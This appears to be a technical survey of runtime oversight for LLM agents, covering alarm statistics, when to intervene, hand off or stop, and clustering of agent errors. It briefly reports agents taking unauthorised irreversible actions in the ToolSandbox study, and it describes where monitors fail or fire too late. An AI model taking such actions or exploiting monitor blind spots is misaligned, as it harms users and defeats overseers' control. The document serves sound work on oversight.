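In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested alarms on agent runs from another project. In those runs, 61% of the failures ended within three steps of starting, and the main alarm caught none of these. It caught about half of the failures that lasted at least nine steps.

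### Tests that need no prior

Shiryaev's rule requires the chance of a fault at each step, which the overseer may not know. The *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, doesn't need it. It keeps a running score

$$W_n=\max\Big\{0,\;W_{n-1}+\log\frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)}\Big\},$$

where $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the probabilities of the latest observation with and without a fault. A flag adds 2.77 to the score and silence subtracts 1.56, but the score never goes below zero, so a long healthy stretch does not hide a later fault. An alarm threshold of log γ guarantees an average of at least γ steps between false alarms. For γ = 1,000 the threshold is 6.9, and three flags in a row exceed it. Among rules with the same average time between false alarms, CUSUM has the smallest delay in the worst case.

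CUSUM still needs the monitor's detection and error rates, but it doesn't use the costs of intervening, so the overseer has to choose γ. The 71% threshold, by contrast, was calculated from those costs.

The score should also count steps rather than seconds. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) replayed 20 recorded coding runs through an alarm whose evidence faded with a half-life of 150 seconds. With one second between actions, the alarm fired a median of 18 times per run. With a minute between actions, only one run reached the threshold. A CUSUM on the errors in the same runs fired at the same steps whatever the pace.

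Another method uses *e-values*, which work like the winnings from a bet against the claim that the run is healthy. The bet starts with a stake of 1, and if the run is healthy, the expected winnings never exceed 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the winnings ever reach 1/α is then at most α. An overseer who raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however long it is and however often the overseer looks. CUSUM, by contrast, will raise a false alarm if a healthy run goes on long enough.

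The overseer has to choose the bet carefully. The simplest one multiplies the winnings by 16 after each flag and by 0.21 after each silent step. It suits an agent that was off track from the start, but after ten silent steps it needs seven flags in a row to bring the winnings to 20, while CUSUM still needs three.

### How alarms perform on real runs

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) applies e-values to language-model agents. After each step, a second model scores the run so far. From a few hundred past runs with known outcomes, the method estimates how much more likely a sequence of scores is in a failing run than in a successful one, and uses that ratio as the winnings. Because the ratio is only an estimate, Ville's inequality no longer guarantees the error rate. The method therefore records the highest ratio that each successful past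 run reached, and sets the threshold so that, with high probability, no more than a permitted share of successful runs will cross it.

They tested the method on six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks, with two tool-using agents and one step-by-step reasoning model. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the results with a 40% limit on false alarms were:

| Rule | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs flagged |
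|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Two rules kept within the limit, and E-valuator caught more than twice as many failures as the other. On a set of mathematics problems, with a 30% limit, it stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the other rules took at least 6.8. But a limit of 30% or 40% is high if a human has to leave other work to answer every alarm. With a 5% limit, split as Sadhuka and colleagues split theirs, the method needs at least 116 successful runs for calibration, and with fewer it never raises an alarm.

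A simpler rule than E-valuator may work about as well. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared E-valuator with a single calibrated threshold on the raw score, using mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations. Neither method consistently caught more failures, and the single threshold raised its alarms earlier. This contradicts Sadhuka and colleagues, who found a single threshold slower and weaker. One possible reason is that Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the failures each method caught, so a method that also catches difficult cases late looks slower.

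*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested alarms on longer agent tasks, including web browsing, customer service and command-line work. Its alarm is a small neural network that reads a structured record of each step and estimates the chance that the run will fail within a chosen number of steps. The network learns only from whether past runs succeeded. With the threshold set for false alarms on 10% of successful runs, it caught 56.1% to 93.0% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. On average, the first alert came with 15% to 39% of the run left, compared with 3% to 12% for older methods. Training the network to predict failures further ahead always gave earlier alerts, but on some benchmarks it caught fewer failures.

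An overseer who limits false alarms still can't judge how far to trust an alert without knowing how often runs fail. Suppose 5% of runs fail, and the alarm flags 56% of those and 10% of the rest. In 1,000 runs, it raises 28 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so a flagged run has a 23% chance of failure. If half of all runs fail, that chance rises to 85%. The overseer therefore needs the base rate to decide whether a takeover is worthwhile, even though these tests were designed to work without it.

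The guarantees also apply only to runs like the ones used for calibration. Dubey calibrated an alarm on one open-weight model, Qwen 2.5, and applied it to another, Llama 3.1, with the same tasks and tools. The alarm went off on 75% of healthy runs, and its scores distinguished failing runs from healthy ones no better than chance. Recalibrating it on Llama 3.1 restored most of its accuracy. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that an operator who detects that runs no longer resemble the calibration runs may need to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them.

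### When the alarm comes too late

A monitor can detect failures almost perfectly and still give no warning. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied language models that fall into endless repetition, where people can identify the word at which the repetition begins. A rule that only checked whether a response had reached the length limit scored almost perfectly on the usual measure of accuracy, but it fired only when the response was over. Probes of the models' internal activity had similar accuracy scores but differed greatly in how often they warned before the repetition began. The typical first alarm came before the repetition began for two models and after it began for a third.

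With AI agents, even when the failure began is uncertain. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, asked language-model judges to mark the first mistake in failed coding runs. Judges from different model families agreed on the exact step in only 21 of 57 cases. The newest judges also found mistakes in nearly all of the successful runs they examined. Shen and colleagues propose a more practical test, which is to restart the agent from successive points in a failed run and find the point after which it can no longer succeed. *SafetyDrift* (2026) finds sharp points of no return in some types of task but not in others. Its monitor detected 94.7% of safety violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred, with false alarms in 11.8% of cases.

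Late detection matters less when the overseer can undo the damage. In Dubey's experiments, restarting flagged runs from the last step that gathered facts recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for simply trying again. Overall success rose from 52% to 73%.

Nagaraj and Lee express the race between detection and damage as a comparison of two times. If the monitors take a reading every Δ seconds, the average detection delay is

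$$\frac{\Delta}{2}+\frac{\Delta\log(1/\alpha)}{D},$$

where *D* is the evidence per reading and α is the false-alarm level. The first term is the average wait for the next reading. The escape time is how long the agent takes to drift from normal operation to its safety limit, and detection plus reaction has to be shorter than that.

In their example, a trading agent drifts towards its borrowing limit and would reach it in 20 seconds. With a reading every tenth of a second, *D* = 0.2 and α = 0.001, detection takes 3.5 seconds and the reaction another 0.05, so the overseer can act in time. With a reading every 30 seconds, the formula gives a detection delay of more than 17 minutes. For these numbers, the longest workable interval between readings is a little over half a second.

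The false-alarm level in the example is less strict than it looks. If 1/α is the average number of readings between false alarms, as in the theory behind the formula, the monitor raises a false alarm about every 100 seconds. Cutting the rate to one a day would lengthen the delay to 6.9 seconds, which is still in time.

Nagaraj and Lee checked the formula in simulations. The delay grew with the alarm threshold at within 2.1% of the predicted rate, but its length differed from the prediction by about 14%. They also found that monitors should watch what the agent attempts, not just the results. When an overseer holds back a misbehaving agent, the results still look normal, but the misbehavior shows immediately in what the agent attempts.

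None of this helps with an act that is both instantaneous and irreversible, such as a wire transfer, because an overseer who learns of it only when it happens has no time to prevent it. Nagaraj and Lee model such acts as arriving at random at a rate Λ, so the chance of at least one within a time *T* is

$$1-e^{-\Lambda T}.$$

They prove that this chance is the same for every runtime policy, regardless of the number of monitors, the threshold or the frequency of readings. This is why they advise making such actions impossible beforehand.

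The proof assumes that nothing the overseer does at runtime changes Λ. That is reasonable if an irreversible act comes without warning, or if the intervention leaves the agent's access in place. But a full takeover can remove that access, and an agent may show signs of trouble before the act. Suppose an off-track agent has a 5% chance of an irreversible act at each step. If nobody intervenes for 50 steps, 92% of faults lead to the act. If an alarm prompts the overseer to take over and remove the agent's access after four steps, the share falls to 19%, which are the faults where the act came before the takeover.

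Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result changes if the act takes time to become final. A settlement delay or confirmation step gives the overseer a chance to stop the act if the delay is longer than detection and reaction combined. For the trading agent, a ten-second hold on every order would be nearly three times the average detection delay. A 3.5-second hold would let through every fault that took longer than average to detect.

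## Is a good prediction of failure enough to decide when to intervene?

Failing runs differ in how much an intervention can help, but the belief thresholds above leave this out for simplicity. They are based on a takeover saving the same 20 units of value whenever the agent is off track, so the overseer only needs to know how likely that is. In practice, one agent may need only the right file path, while another has already deleted the data it was supposed to analyse. A *failure score*, a monitor's estimate of the probability that the agent fails if left alone, can be equally high for both.

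The theory compares the value of waiting with the value of intervening, which the intervention operator gives. A failure score is evidence only about the value of waiting. It is enough to decide when to intervene if interventions work about equally well in every state, but in several experiments from 2026 they did not.

### Equal risk, opposite decisions

Suppose a completed task is worth 1, a failed task −1, and a task the overseer stops early 0. Handing the task to a stronger program subtracts 0.05 from the result. The agent has an 80% chance of failure in each of two states, so letting it continue is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 in both. In the first state, the stronger program would succeed 90% of the time, so a handoff is worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.75. In the second, it would succeed only 10% of the time, so a handoff is worth 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = −0.85. The overseer should hand off in the first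 state and stop the task in the second. If stopping were impossible, the overseer should let the agent continue in the second state.

If the two states are equally common, an overseer who knows only the 80% figure can do no better than stop every such task, which gives an average of 0. An overseer who can tell the states apart averages 0.375. This difference remains even if the 80% figure is exactly right.

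Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, work out when a summary of the agent's run, such as a failure score, is enough for the right decision. Let $Q_{\text{int}}(x)$ be the expected result of intervening at state *x*, costs included, and $Q_{\text{cont}}(x)$ the expected result of letting the agent continue. The difference between them is the advantage of intervening. With only these two choices, a summary *g*(*x*) is sufficient if and only if the overseer can tell from it whether the advantage is positive or negative, leaving ties aside. If the summary is not sufficient, even the best rule based on it loses

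$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q_a(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[Q_a(x)\mid g(x)\big]\Big].$$

The first term is the value of choosing the best action *a* at every state. The second is the value of choosing the best action for each value of the summary. In the example, the first term is 0.375 and the second is 0.

Recalibrating the score so that runs scored at 80% fail 80% of the time does not recover this loss. Recalibration changes the scores but keeps their order, so the overseer can use a threshold to select exactly the same sets of states as before. Calibration still matters to an overseer who calculates the threshold from costs, because that calculation needs true probabilities, but not to one who tunes the threshold on past results.

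A failure score is enough if the intervention always works. Suppose a right answer to a mathematics problem scores 1, a wrong one scores −0.5, and a perfect check subtracts 0.1. If the probability of failure is *p*, continuing is worth 1 − 1.5*p* on average, while checking is worth 0.9 whatever the state of the run. The overseer should check whenever *p* is above 1/15, and knowing anything else about the run would not improve the decision.

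### Trying every action from the same point

Ordinary logs record only what happened after the action somebody took, so they don't show how much better or worse the alternatives would have been. Zhang and colleagues solved this by using tasks they could replay. They returned an agent to a chosen point in an earlier run, checked that the replay matched the original step by step, and then tried each option from there: letting the agent continue, having an expert take over, or stopping the run.

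Most of their evidence comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding an object and heating it. The agents were two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the expert was the simulator's planning program. A success scored 1 and a failure −1, with small penalties for steps and handoffs.

Zhang and colleagues then trained simple statistical models on these results, varying what they trained the models to predict. They kept the inputs, model type and method of setting thresholds the same, except that the last row of the table needs a rule for two predictions instead of one. Regret here is the average shortfall from the best of the three options on tasks outside the training data.

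| What the model learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 |
| The value of continuing | 0.451 |
| The advantage of handing off | 0.152 |
| Whether the expert succeeds | 0.124 |
| The value of handing off | 0.094 |
| The values of continuing and handing off | 0.069 |

Changing the label from failure to the value of handing off removed about four fifths of the regret. Using the advantage alone did slightly worse, probably because the overseer can also stop the run. A negative advantage can mean either that the agent is doing well without help or that nobody can save the run, and the overseer should stop only in the second case.

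The failure score was reasonably accurate, but it gave similar values to runs that needed different treatment. Among states with a failure score above 0.7, a handoff was the best choice in 46% and stopping in 48%. Recalibration did not separate these cases. When Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the agent's stated confidence, its average calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret stayed at 0.318. They measured this regret on pooled data, so it is not comparable with the figures in the table.

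In a second set of runs, with decision points spread evenly through each task, the same change of label cut regret from 0.295 to 0.098. A handoff was the best choice at 78% of these points. An overseer who handed over every time had a regret of 0.263, slightly lower than the 0.286 for the standard rule based on a failure score.

A real overseer would do worse than the perfect planner, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 finished the task after a handoff. The test used 300 new household tasks, and each rule could trigger a handoff after any step.

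| Rule | Handoffs | Success | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0% | 24% | −0.719 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | −0.391 |
| Hand off or stop on failure score | 48% | 37% | −0.146 |
| Hand off or stop on predicted values | 35% | 45% | 0.020 |

The rule trained on intervention results handed off less often and succeeded more often. Acting on the failure score still raised success by 13 percentage points over leaving the agent alone. Both rules look less impressive when judged by average value. Stopping every task after one step scores −0.010, and the best rule scored only 0.03 higher, partly because a failure subtracts as much as a success adds. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't say how much of the improvement came from better handoffs and how much from better decisions to stop.

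Unlike the theory, their labels define the value of continuing as the result if the agent runs to the end without help, which leaves out the chance of a later handoff. The labels therefore undervalue waiting, as the one-shot calculation in the last section did. A rule trained on the full value of waiting might do even better.

The benefit was much smaller on other tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, regret fell only from 0.423 to 0.394. On HotpotQA it fell from 0.436 to 0.417, a difference that could be due to chance. In both cases, the intervention asked the same model to work out its answer again. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this with a hypothetical check that was always right, the benefit on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, so the weak intervention had probably limited the benefit there. On HotpotQA it rose only from 0.043 to 0.052, which suggests that the failure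 score already contained most of the information needed for the decision.

### Recoveries and disruptions

An intervention can also ruin a run that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that reads an agent's steps and predicts failure. On test steps from only 21 tasks, its AUROC was 0.94, meaning a random step from a failing run got a higher failure score than a random step from a successful run 94% of the time. When the predicted probability of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a message warning that the action might lead to failure.

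On HotpotQA, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38% and Qwen-3-8B's from 57% to 53%, while GLM-4.7's stayed at 70%. The critic and threshold were the same for all three agents, so the harm from intervening depended on the agent.

To see when such a system helps, run the same tasks with and without it. Let *p* be the share that fail without intervention. Of these, let the recovery rate *r* be the share that succeed with it. Of the tasks that succeed without intervention, let the disruption rate *d* be the share that fail with it. The system gains *pr* successes per task and loses (1 − *p*)*d*, so the success rate changes by

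$$pr-(1-p)d.$$

This is positive when *p*(*r* + *d*) > *d*, or

$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}.$$

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, so the threshold for intervening was 0.56/0.68, or 82%. Because the failure rate was above this threshold, intervention should help even though it disrupted more than half of the runs that would have succeeded. In 1,000 such tasks, it would rescue about 107 of the 893 failures and disrupt about 60 of the 107 successes, a gain of 4.7 percentage points in the success rate.

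The full test on 202 tasks found a gain, as the pilot predicted, but a smaller one. The agent failed 94% of these tasks without help, and at that failure rate the pilot's figures imply a gain of about 8 points. The best version, the warning message, raised the success rate by 2.8 points, from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues treat this as evidence only that the effect is positive, since their test could reliably detect only gains of about 4 points or more. A small pilot gives an imprecise estimate of the disruption rate. Even if each of the 50 tasks ran three times, an agent that succeeds 11% of the time would produce only about 16 successes from which to estimate it.

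Luck also affects both rates. An agent that chooses its actions partly at random may succeed at a task once and fail it the next time without intervention. If two attempts at a task were independent, an intervention that did nothing would seem to recover a share 1 − *p* of the failures and disrupt a share *p* of the successes. The threshold would then equal *p*, correctly showing no gain, but neither rate would measure the effect of intervening. The pilot's recovery rate of 12% is hardly above the 11% of tasks that the agent completed without intervention.

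The condition also leaves out the effort of intervening. A gain of 4.7 points is one extra success for every 21 tasks. If each task drew two interventions, each extra success would take more than 40 interventions. That may be acceptable if the intervention is an automatic message, but not if a human has to read the log each time.

Much of the harm to MiniMax-M2.1 came from interventions that led to further interventions. The share of HotpotQA questions it left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%. Vasudev and colleagues describe a run in which an agent immediately knew which actor from the TV series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic objected, the agent began searching, the critic objected to the search, and the agent ran out of steps without giving its answer. In all the disrupted runs they examined, the agent had been right within its first two steps. They recommend forbidding interventions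 that early.

Their explanation in terms of rates is less secure than the drop itself. For the success rate to fall 26 points from 64%, the disruption rate must be at least 40%. But the counts they publish for MiniMax-M2.1, pooled over two benchmarks, give a disruption rate of only 35%. They include 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries, which would leave the success rate almost unchanged. The condition still holds because it is arithmetic, but these counts can't explain why this agent's success rate fell so much more than the others'.

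### How the alarm and the remedy combine

The recovery and disruption rates depend on both the alarm and what happens after it. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, separate the two for the simplest remedy, which is to discard a run and start again with the remaining budget. Let β be the share of failing runs that the alarm catches, α the share of successful runs it wrongly flags, and *s* the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds. A recovery needs a correct alarm and a successful restart, while a disruption needs a false alarm and a failed restart. For a single task, this gives

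$$r=\beta s,\qquad d=\alpha(1-s).$$

Suppose an agent fails half the time and is monitored by an alarm with β = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The alarm is right in 90% of cases, but the effect of restarting when it fires depends on *s*, the probability that a fresh attempt succeeds. Restarting lowers the success rate by 5 points if *s* is 0, leaves it unchanged if *s* is 0.1, and raises it by 35 points if *s* is 0.8. For restarting to raise the success rate, the agent's failure rate must exceed 50% when *s* is 0.1, but only 2.7% when *s* is 0.8.

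When tasks vary in difficulty, the alarm will go off most often on the hard ones, where a fresh attempt is also likely to fail. The recovery rate is therefore lower than an overseer would expect from the average values of β and *s*.

Jain and Vedam also measured a simple restart rule on coding problems. An agent had 30 calls to its language model, and the rule restarted any run that had not solved the problem after 16. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the rule raised the success rate by 2.3 points on the first seven problems. That gain came from a single failed attempt and disappeared when they included twelve more problems. DeepSeek V4 Flash often found its solutions after the sixteenth call, so having no solution by then was normal for that model, and the same rule lowered its success rate by 42 points.

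An accurate alarm may also come too late to be worth acting on. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates a robot monitor that resets the task when it detects no progress. The monitor caught 87.9% of failures, but on average only after 133 of the 220 steps that a failed attempt takes, so a reset saved little time. Resetting would have been worthwhile only if the monitor had raised false alarms on fewer than 1.01% of successful attempts, but it did so on 7.25%. Its designers had aimed for 5%. Limits of this kind are common, but they can be several times too high when they are set without considering the remedy.

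### Overriding some of the time

Selective overrides did better in *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, October 2026). The study used ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent uses software tools and talks to a user. At 1,036 points, the researchers tried each available type of next step: asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. They then let the agent finish the task. They used the results to train a controller to predict the success, cost and risk of each type of step. During a task, the controller chooses the type of the next step and the agent carries it out.

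A controller that overrode the agent at 93% of decision points lowered the average score by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues then added a rule that returns control to the agent for the rest of the task once the controller has proposed the same type of step three times in a row. The override rate fell to 23%, and the score rose to 0.034 above that of the agent alone. Two runs of the unmodified agent differed by only 0.007, so the gain was larger than the usual variation between runs.

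The controller had learned the value of overriding the agent once and then letting the agent make all later decisions. That value no longer applied when the controller overrode the agent at nearly every step, because the value of an intervention always depends on the rule followed afterward.

This evidence supports restraint more than it supports the controller's judgment. A simpler rule that overrode about as often, but always with the same type of step, gained 0.008, and Liu and colleagues could not establish that the trained controller was better. On new kinds of task, the controller identified the best step no better than chance, although the complete system still scored 0.022 to 0.058 higher than the agent alone. For two of the three agents tested on these tasks, the results varied enough across kinds of task that the true gain could be zero. Serious errors, such as unauthorised irreversible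 actions, also became slightly more common wherever Liu and colleagues reported them, so an overseer concerned mainly with safety should not count the higher scores as an improvement.

The value of a small intervention is also hard to measure. When Liu and colleagues repeated their trials, the best type of step changed at 345 of 725 points (48%). When Zhang and colleagues repeated theirs on household tasks, the best action changed at only 4% of points. A complete handoff to an expert usually has a large effect, while one forced step often makes little difference. When the difference is that small, chance decides which option looks best.

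### Why the results differ

Differences in what the intervention tells the agent seem to explain much of the disagreement. The critic's warning told the agent only that its action might fail and asked it to reconsider. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a different critic, which tells a coding agent what is going wrong and suggests a direction without writing the commands. This critic raised the success rates of six agents by 5.6 to 16.0 points on a standard set of software problems. It commented every five or ten steps whether or not the agent was in trouble, so these gains did not depend on an alarm.

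The quality of the advice also mattered. With one agent, GPT-OSS-120B, an untrained critic working from similar instructions lowered the success rate from 20.4% to 16.8%, while the trained one raised it to 34.8%. But longer messages aren't always better. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen-3-8B did a little better and MiniMax-M2.1 did much worse.

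Advice can also turn into a takeover, with the critic doing much of the agent's work. Gandhi and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B solved 8.8% of the problems without a critic, 26.8% with general advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 40.6% when that model could suggest exact commands. In nearly half of a sample of 50 problems, the agent copied more than 30% of its final code from the critic.

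The second difference is the strength of whoever takes over. On the same household simulation, warnings to an 8-billion-parameter agent gained at most 2.8 points, while selectively handing similar-sized agents' tasks to GPT-5.4 gained 21. Zhang and colleagues also asked the original agents to reflect or make a new plan. In a small trial, this did better than simply continuing at no more than one of the eight points tested. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) reports that, over 274 tasks in the same simulation, handoffs from a weaker to a stronger model rescued 113 tasks that the weaker model would have failed and spoiled only two that it would have completed.

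Even a stronger model that takes over from an agent has to start from the state the agent left. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) finds that a stronger model that takes over midway, with the full record of the weaker model's work, closes less than half of the quality gap between them: 47% for a pair of Claude models and 36% for a pair of GPT models. Results improved when the stronger model did not see that record. Later handoffs also work less well. On 75 tasks in *TACIT-Switch* that the stronger model could complete from the start, it succeeded on 56 when it took over three actions before the recommended point, 52 at that point and 47 three actions after it. Waiting for more evidence therefore allows harm in the meantime and also makes the intervention less likely to work.

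The last difference is how often the agent succeeds without help. The agents that Gandhi and colleagues improved had solved 3% to 22% of the problems alone, so the critic had few successes to disrupt. MiniMax-M2.1 had answered 64% of its questions correctly alone. No study varied the base success rate while holding the agent, the task and the intervention fixed, so the separate effects of these differences remain uncertain.

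Most of these results also come from small agents. Zhang and colleagues used agents with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues used agents with 4 to 14 billion. Vasudev and colleagues got their main positive result with an 8-billion-parameter agent and a 0.6-billion-parameter critic, although MiniMax-M2.1, the agent that intervention harmed most, is a large model. Stronger agents fail less often, which makes the condition for intervening harder to meet. For an agent that fails one task in ten, the recovery rate must be more than nine times the disruption rate. With the rates from the ALFWorld pilot, intervening on such an agent would cut its success rate from 90% to about 41%.

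## Does a record of recent errors help decide when to take over?

An agent's recent errors can help an overseer decide when to take over if errors come in clusters. The earlier belief update assumed a single fault that persists, so it left out the possibility that one error causes the next. Yan and colleagues built their delegation model on that possibility in a September 2026 paper, revised in November. They first checked records of AI agents to see whether past errors help predict later ones, then simulated an overseer who uses the history of errors to choose when to take over and when to hand back control.

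### How one error raises the risk of another

The standard model of clustered events is the *Hawkes process*. Alan Hawkes introduced it in 1971, and seismologists adapted it to earthquakes and their aftershocks. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, define it by the rate at which events arrive, given everything that has happened so far. In the most common version, the rate at time *t* is

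$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{T_i<t}\alpha\,e^{-\beta(t-T_i)},$$

where μ is the background rate and the $T_i$ are the times of earlier events. Each event immediately adds α to the rate, and the addition then fades at rate β. If α is zero, this is a Poisson process, in which past events say nothing about future ones.

Suppose a coding agent has a background rate of 0.5 incidents per hour. Each incident raises the rate by 1 per hour, and this increase halves every 21 minutes (β = 2). In a quiet period, the chance of an incident in the next half hour is 22%. Right after an incident it is 43%, and right after a second incident 15 minutes later it is 53%. After two hours without another incident, the chance falls back to about 23%.

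Each incident directly triggers an average of η = α/β others. This number is called the *branching ratio*, and it is 0.5 here. Those incidents trigger others in turn, for an average total of η/(1 − η) = 1, so preventing one incident prevents two on average, including the first. According to *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (2020), η is also the share of incidents that earlier ones triggered. The long-run rate is μ/(1 − η), which is one incident per hour here, twice the background rate.

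Supervision that weakens this chain helps most when the branching ratio η is high. If checking the agent's work halves η, the long-run incident rate falls by a third when η starts at 0.5, but by two thirds, from 2.5 incidents per hour to 0.83, when η starts at 0.8.

The overseer can calculate the current incident rate without remembering every incident, using a running total that goes up by 1 at each incident and fades in between. Laub and colleagues note that with exponential fading, the current rate predicts future incidents as well as the full history does. The overseer can therefore add this rate to the state and use the same switching theory as before.

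Errors can also cluster without causing each other. Suppose 80% of tasks are easy and have 0.25 incidents per hour, while the other 20% are hard and have 1.5. The average rate is again 0.5 per hour. After an incident at the very start of a task, the overseer should expect 1 per hour, because the task is now more likely to be a hard one. The incident is a useful warning in either case, but correcting it prevents later incidents only if it would have caused them.

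### Evidence from agents' logs

The main evidence comes from *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of step-by-step records of 635,886 sessions in 40,565 public repositories on GitHub, a website where developers share code. Nearly all the sessions used GitHub's own Copilot agent. The collection includes failed sessions, which matters for a study of errors.

Yan and colleagues found 161 incidents of two types in 163 sessions from five of these repositories. In an *action incident*, the agent tries something invalid, such as reading the script at the wrong path in the Azure session described earlier. In a *state incident*, it makes a claim about the project that the log contradicts, such as its claim about npm three minutes later.

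They fitted two models to 85 of the sessions. In the simpler one, the incident rate depends on the time since the session started and the family of language model running the agent. In the other, the rate also depends on past incidents of each type, whose effect fades over roughly one to three minutes. They then tested both models on the other 78 sessions, which contained 52 incidents and came from the most recent tasks in each repository.

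The test score is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the observed incidents and the quiet periods between them. Memory raised the score by 15.3, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 25.2. Averaged over the 52 incidents, this gain makes the observed data about 1.34 times as probable per incident. Two thirds of the gain came from predicting when an incident would happen, and the rest from predicting its type.

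Incident history also helped across 950 runs from ODCV-Bench, a set of tasks that give agents conflicting goals and constraints. An incident here was a failed command, such as one that called an unknown tool or left out a required argument, and 270 of 9,017 decisions had one. Using incident history improved the held-out score by 38.1, or 4.2 per thousand decisions (90% interval 1.9 to 7.0).

The coefficients that Yan and colleagues publish for the benchmark imply that, for a decision with one tool call, a failure adds about 7 percentage points to the chance of another failure at the next decision, and about 2 points at the third. The average failure rate is 3%, so even straight after a failure, about nine in ten decisions go through without another. A recent failure is therefore a reason to watch more closely, but by itself a weak reason for a human to take over.

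### How far to trust the log results

The labels for the GitHub sessions came from "contextual assistant review", presumably review by an AI assistant, with some consistency checks. Yan and colleagues excluded any session with a doubtful action or claim they couldn't settle. That left 86 of 209 sessions in the latest round of review, and these may be simpler than typical ones. The researchers acknowledge that this selection limits how far the results generalize. For the benchmark, they assigned labels by fixed rules and spot-checked 31 of the failures.

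The evidence for clustering in the GitHub data comes from few sessions. Only eight of the 78 test sessions had more than one incident, and only 23 of the 52 incidents came after an earlier one. The memory model has 80 weights for past incidents, fitted to 109 training incidents, although a penalty keeps the weights small. In one of the five repositories, adding memory made the predictions slightly worse.

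Yan and colleagues had also examined these data before. On an earlier test set of 26 sessions, the gain was 5.8, with a 95% interval that included zero. They then moved 52 sessions from training to testing and refitted the models. They describe the new result as exploratory, and its interval doesn't account for the earlier searching or for errors in the labels.

The GitHub clock runs from a session's creation to its completion, including idle time, and the 163 sessions average about six days each. An agent makes no errors while idle, so its errors bunch together on this clock even if none causes another. The simpler model accounts for the time since the start but not for pauses partway through. The benchmark data avoid this problem because they count decisions instead of minutes.

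On the benchmark, memory improved the held-out score by 38.1, but it added only 12.2 when the researchers fitted both models to all the runs and scored them on the same runs. This is odd because a new term usually helps more on the data used to fit it. One possible explanation is that some combinations of agent and task are more prone to failure. The simpler model can partly learn which ones from the runs it was fitted to, but on a new combination, a model needs memory to learn this from the first failure. The improvement would then come more from detecting hard tasks than from detecting chains of errors.

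Experiments are better evidence of cause. Yan and colleagues cite one in which researchers put wrong steps into a language model's context, and its accuracy on later steps fell. This happened at every model size, but not in the tested versions that reason before answering. Today's agents often reason this way, so their errors may be less likely to cause further errors.

### The simulated project

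The control model assumes the chain is real. It represents a project's quality as a single number that rises with work and otherwise falls. In human mode, the human chooses how much work to do and how much effort *e* to put into checking, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In agent mode, a fixed program sets the amount of work without accounting for the incidents it causes, and checking effort is almost zero. State incidents lower quality directly, and action incidents distort the agent's decisions for a while. Both kinds make quality more volatile.

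Incidents of type *j* arrive at the rate

$$\lambda_j(t)=\mu_j+(1-e)\,H_j(t),$$

where $H_j$ is the contribution of past incidents. Full checking removes that contribution but leaves the background rate, which totals 0.6 incidents per unit of time. Without checking, each incident eventually triggers an average of 0.5 more, as in the illustration, although its influence fades more slowly.

The overseer's score is the value of the project minus several penalties. Human control subtracts 3.25 per unit of time plus up to 2 for work and checking, while agent control subtracts between 1.5 and 2.5. Each handoff subtracts 0.2, and volatility carries a large penalty. A run lasts eight units of time.

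### Choosing a rate of switching

In earlier sections, the overseer switched when the state reached a threshold. Here the overseer chooses a *switching rate* ν, and the handoff happens at a random time. At a rate of 2, it comes after half a unit of time on average. The rate can't exceed 4, and a rate of ν costs 0.15ν² per unit of time.

Let *G* be how much better the expected future score would be in the other mode. Over a short time, a rate of ν yields ν(*G* − 0.2) on average, because a handoff gains *G* and costs 0.2. After subtracting 0.15ν², the best choice is

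$$\nu^*=\frac{G-0.2}{0.3},$$

kept between 0 and 4. With exact timing, an overseer would switch as soon as *G* reached 0.2. With rates, the overseer starts at zero there and raises the rate gradually, reaching the maximum when *G* is 1.4. There is still a gap between takeover and hand-back, because the overseer doesn't switch in either direction while the two modes differ by less than 0.2.

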